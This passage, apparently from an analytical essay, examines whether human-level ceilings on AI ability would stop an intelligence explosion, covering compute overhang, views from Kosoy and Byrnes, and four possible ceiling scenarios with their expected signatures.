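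The six-year figure assumes that AI can do all software research, so it doesn't apply if a ceiling leaves some of that work to people. The economic loop could still help then, because companies could use higher profits to buy more chips and hire more people. But it would take longer, since chips and data centres take years to build. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, improvements that companies share can also make AI research as a whole amplify itself, even when no single company's research does.

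Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress. Research taste is an obvious candidate, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists it among the things economists still need to model.

### Could expert-level systems find a way past the ceiling?

The researchers who designed AlphaGo Zero could not have beaten Lee Sedol at Go, but they invented a way to train it past human level without human games. If expert-level AI can do what such researchers do, it could presumably invent methods like this too, and its successors might have no ceiling. I think this is the best reason to doubt that a ceiling would last. Inventing such methods doesn't require superhuman insight, and Chan and colleagues include new paradigms among the software advances that automated research might produce.

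The automated researchers might also find such a method quickly. Suppose 5,000 human researchers would need ten years to find it. A million expert-level copies would be 200 times as many researchers, so with $\lambda = 0.7$ they would make progress about 41 times as fast and finish in about three months. If one of the ten years is spent on experiments that have to run one after another at today's speed, the copies would need about fifteen months.

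But this only works if the ceiling is high enough. The people who invented self-play and the transformer were unusually good researchers, and a million copies of a merely competent researcher might never have the necessary idea. The new method would also have to solve the right problem. Developers already have self-play and reinforcement learning, but in many fields they lack fast, reliable feedback. A better learning algorithm could learn more from each result, but it couldn't make the results of a ten-year experiment arrive sooner.

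### How long an imitation plateau would last

When GPT-3 was still a leading language model, Vanessa Kosoy discussed in an online exchange how long an "imitation plateau" would last. Another participant argued that it would be short, because once models could do useful human jobs, they could also write training data for their successors, including long streams of thought like those of a very intelligent and well-educated person. The resulting systems would speed up research even if they were no smarter than the smartest people. In this participant's view, the plateau would last only if these systems could not be run faster than people and stayed less effective than highly intelligent people.

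On this view, the length of the plateau depends on the "compute overhang", meaning the computing power available beyond what the first human-level systems need. Kosoy agreed that this was the main factor and that the plateau could be quite short. But she pointed out that the overhang partly depends on what imitation fails to capture. A system that lacks some ingredient of human intelligence might need far more computing power to produce the same thoughts, which would leave less to spare. Speeding up progress with such systems could still take years.

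She also doubted that training on streams of thought would lead to superintelligence. A model that learns to reproduce someone's thoughts has to learn the person's phrasing as well as their ideas. It has no way to distinguish which of these matters for solving the problem, so imitation could be harder than solving the problem directly.

The workforce estimates made since then suggest a large overhang. Even if an expert-level system cost a thousand times as much to run as today's models, current trends would offset the extra cost in two to three years. This kind of plateau could last roughly that long. It would last longer if companies stopped adding chips.

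Kosoy also suggested that a shortage of data could hold AI research back. There are far fewer competent AI researchers than people in general, so developers might be able to train a model to imitate an average office worker long before they could train one to imitate a researcher. Long projects make the shortage worse, because chance events affect what a person does over several months, and a model needs many examples to separate their effects from the person's reasoning. AI could then automate many ordinary jobs while still being unable to do research. This is less of a concern now that developers also train models on the models' own attempts, but few of those attempts last for months.

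### A different kind of learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, agrees that language models have a ceiling but expects an explosion anyway. He thinks the models' abilities come almost entirely from imitating human text, whereas humans invented language, farming and science with nobody to copy. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome, so he infers that intelligence has a relatively simple core that researchers have not found yet.

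Byrnes expects a brain-like system to cross the human range very quickly. He compares it to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to get to the level of a skilled human player and little more to get far beyond it. He guesses that once such a system did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of further research and no more than two years. He thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. The leap wouldn't depend on recursive self-improvement, and he expects language models to contribute only as useful research tools.

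One critic replied that a weaker version of the new method would come first, and that developers would combine it with language models. Nearly any learning method can use imitation as well as trial and error. A brain-like system that also learned from human text would probably become useful sooner and at a lower level of ability, so AI would pass through the human range more gradually.

Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. A person who hears something she doesn't understand can ask what it means, whereas a model trained on the same words learns to repeat them. He thinks a habit of repeating would get in the way of understanding. The evidence from AlphaGo Master is mixed. Starting from human games did not keep it at human level, but it lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them.

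The critic also disputes the comparison with AlphaZero. Go programs took years to get through the range of human skill, and going from a skilled player to far beyond the best one probably took 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He expects AI in general to improve more slowly around the level of top humans, by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

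Both sides are guessing about a system that doesn't exist. The brain shows that much more efficient learning is possible, but not how much work it would take to turn a first useful version of such a system into a superhuman one. The case for a gradual transition seems stronger to me, because developers have an incentive to use the human data they already have. But if Byrnes is right, years of slow progress in language models would not be evidence against a sudden explosion.

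### Four possible ceilings

What a ceiling would do to an explosion depends on where it is and how firm it is.

| | What grows | What stops the acceleration | What we would observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling below the best experts | The amount of research that AI can do | The best people's time | AI does nearly all the work, but progress speeds up once and then slows |
| Ceiling at the best experts | The number and speed of expert-level researchers | Slow experiments and training, or falling returns to research | Expert work gets much cheaper, but no AI system surpasses the best people |
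| Slower progress beyond experts | The workforce, and more slowly its ability | Research gets harder faster than the systems improve | AI surpasses experts, but each further gain takes more computing power |
| No ceiling where results can be checked | Skill at tasks with clear feedback | Work without quick feedback | Superhuman mathematics and programming, with ordinary judgement |

If AI hit a hard ceiling below the best experts, its share of the work would be a misleading sign of how fast research was advancing. If people did only the last 2%, a measure such as Anthropic's R&D Automation Index might be at 98% just as progress began to slow. The pay of the best researchers would be more informative, because companies would bid heavily for the few people whose time limited the rest of the work, while demand for other researchers fell.

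If AI could match the best experts but not surpass them, it could do every research task, so the $1/s$ limit would disappear. Whether progress then accelerated would depend on $r$ and on how far researchers could substitute for experiments. Genewein and colleagues expect that once artificial researchers match human ones, more effective computing power would directly increase research output. They cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. An automated workforce would grow that much on the same chips after just over four doublings of software efficiency. This ceiling also seems the least likely to last, since the systems would be as good as the people who found ways past earlier ceilings.

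If AI can surpass experts but does so slowly, an explosion remains possible. In Tadepalli's baseline, one could still happen as long as capability grew at more than 29% of its recent rate. At 29%, the time horizon would double about every fifteen months instead of every 131 days. With the median result from his simulations, capability would have to grow at more than half its recent rate.

Improvement that is slow per unit of computing power might also be fast in calendar time. If training efficiency triples every year, the same chips can do the equivalent of ten times as much training after about 25 months. On the critic's estimate, that would raise ability by 1.2 standard deviations. If a large workforce of expert-level systems made efficiency improve ten times as fast, the same gain would take two and a half months.

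Without a ceiling on checkable work, AI could become superhuman at writing proofs and fast programs while people still chose the research direction. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture and Fable 5's weak score on TASTE already show some of this pattern. Chan and colleagues note that superhuman ability in a few narrow fields, long before general superhuman ability, would give society more time to respond.

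The $1/s$ limit would apply here too, but $s$, the share of work that stays at human speed, would depend on which research choices lack quick feedback. Companies can change that by recording more choices and their results. A company could test whether the limit was weakening by giving AI systems and its senior researchers equal computing budgets and letting each group choose its own experiments. If the AI systems' choices regularly produced better models, the company could let the systems make more of these decisions, and $s$ would shrink.
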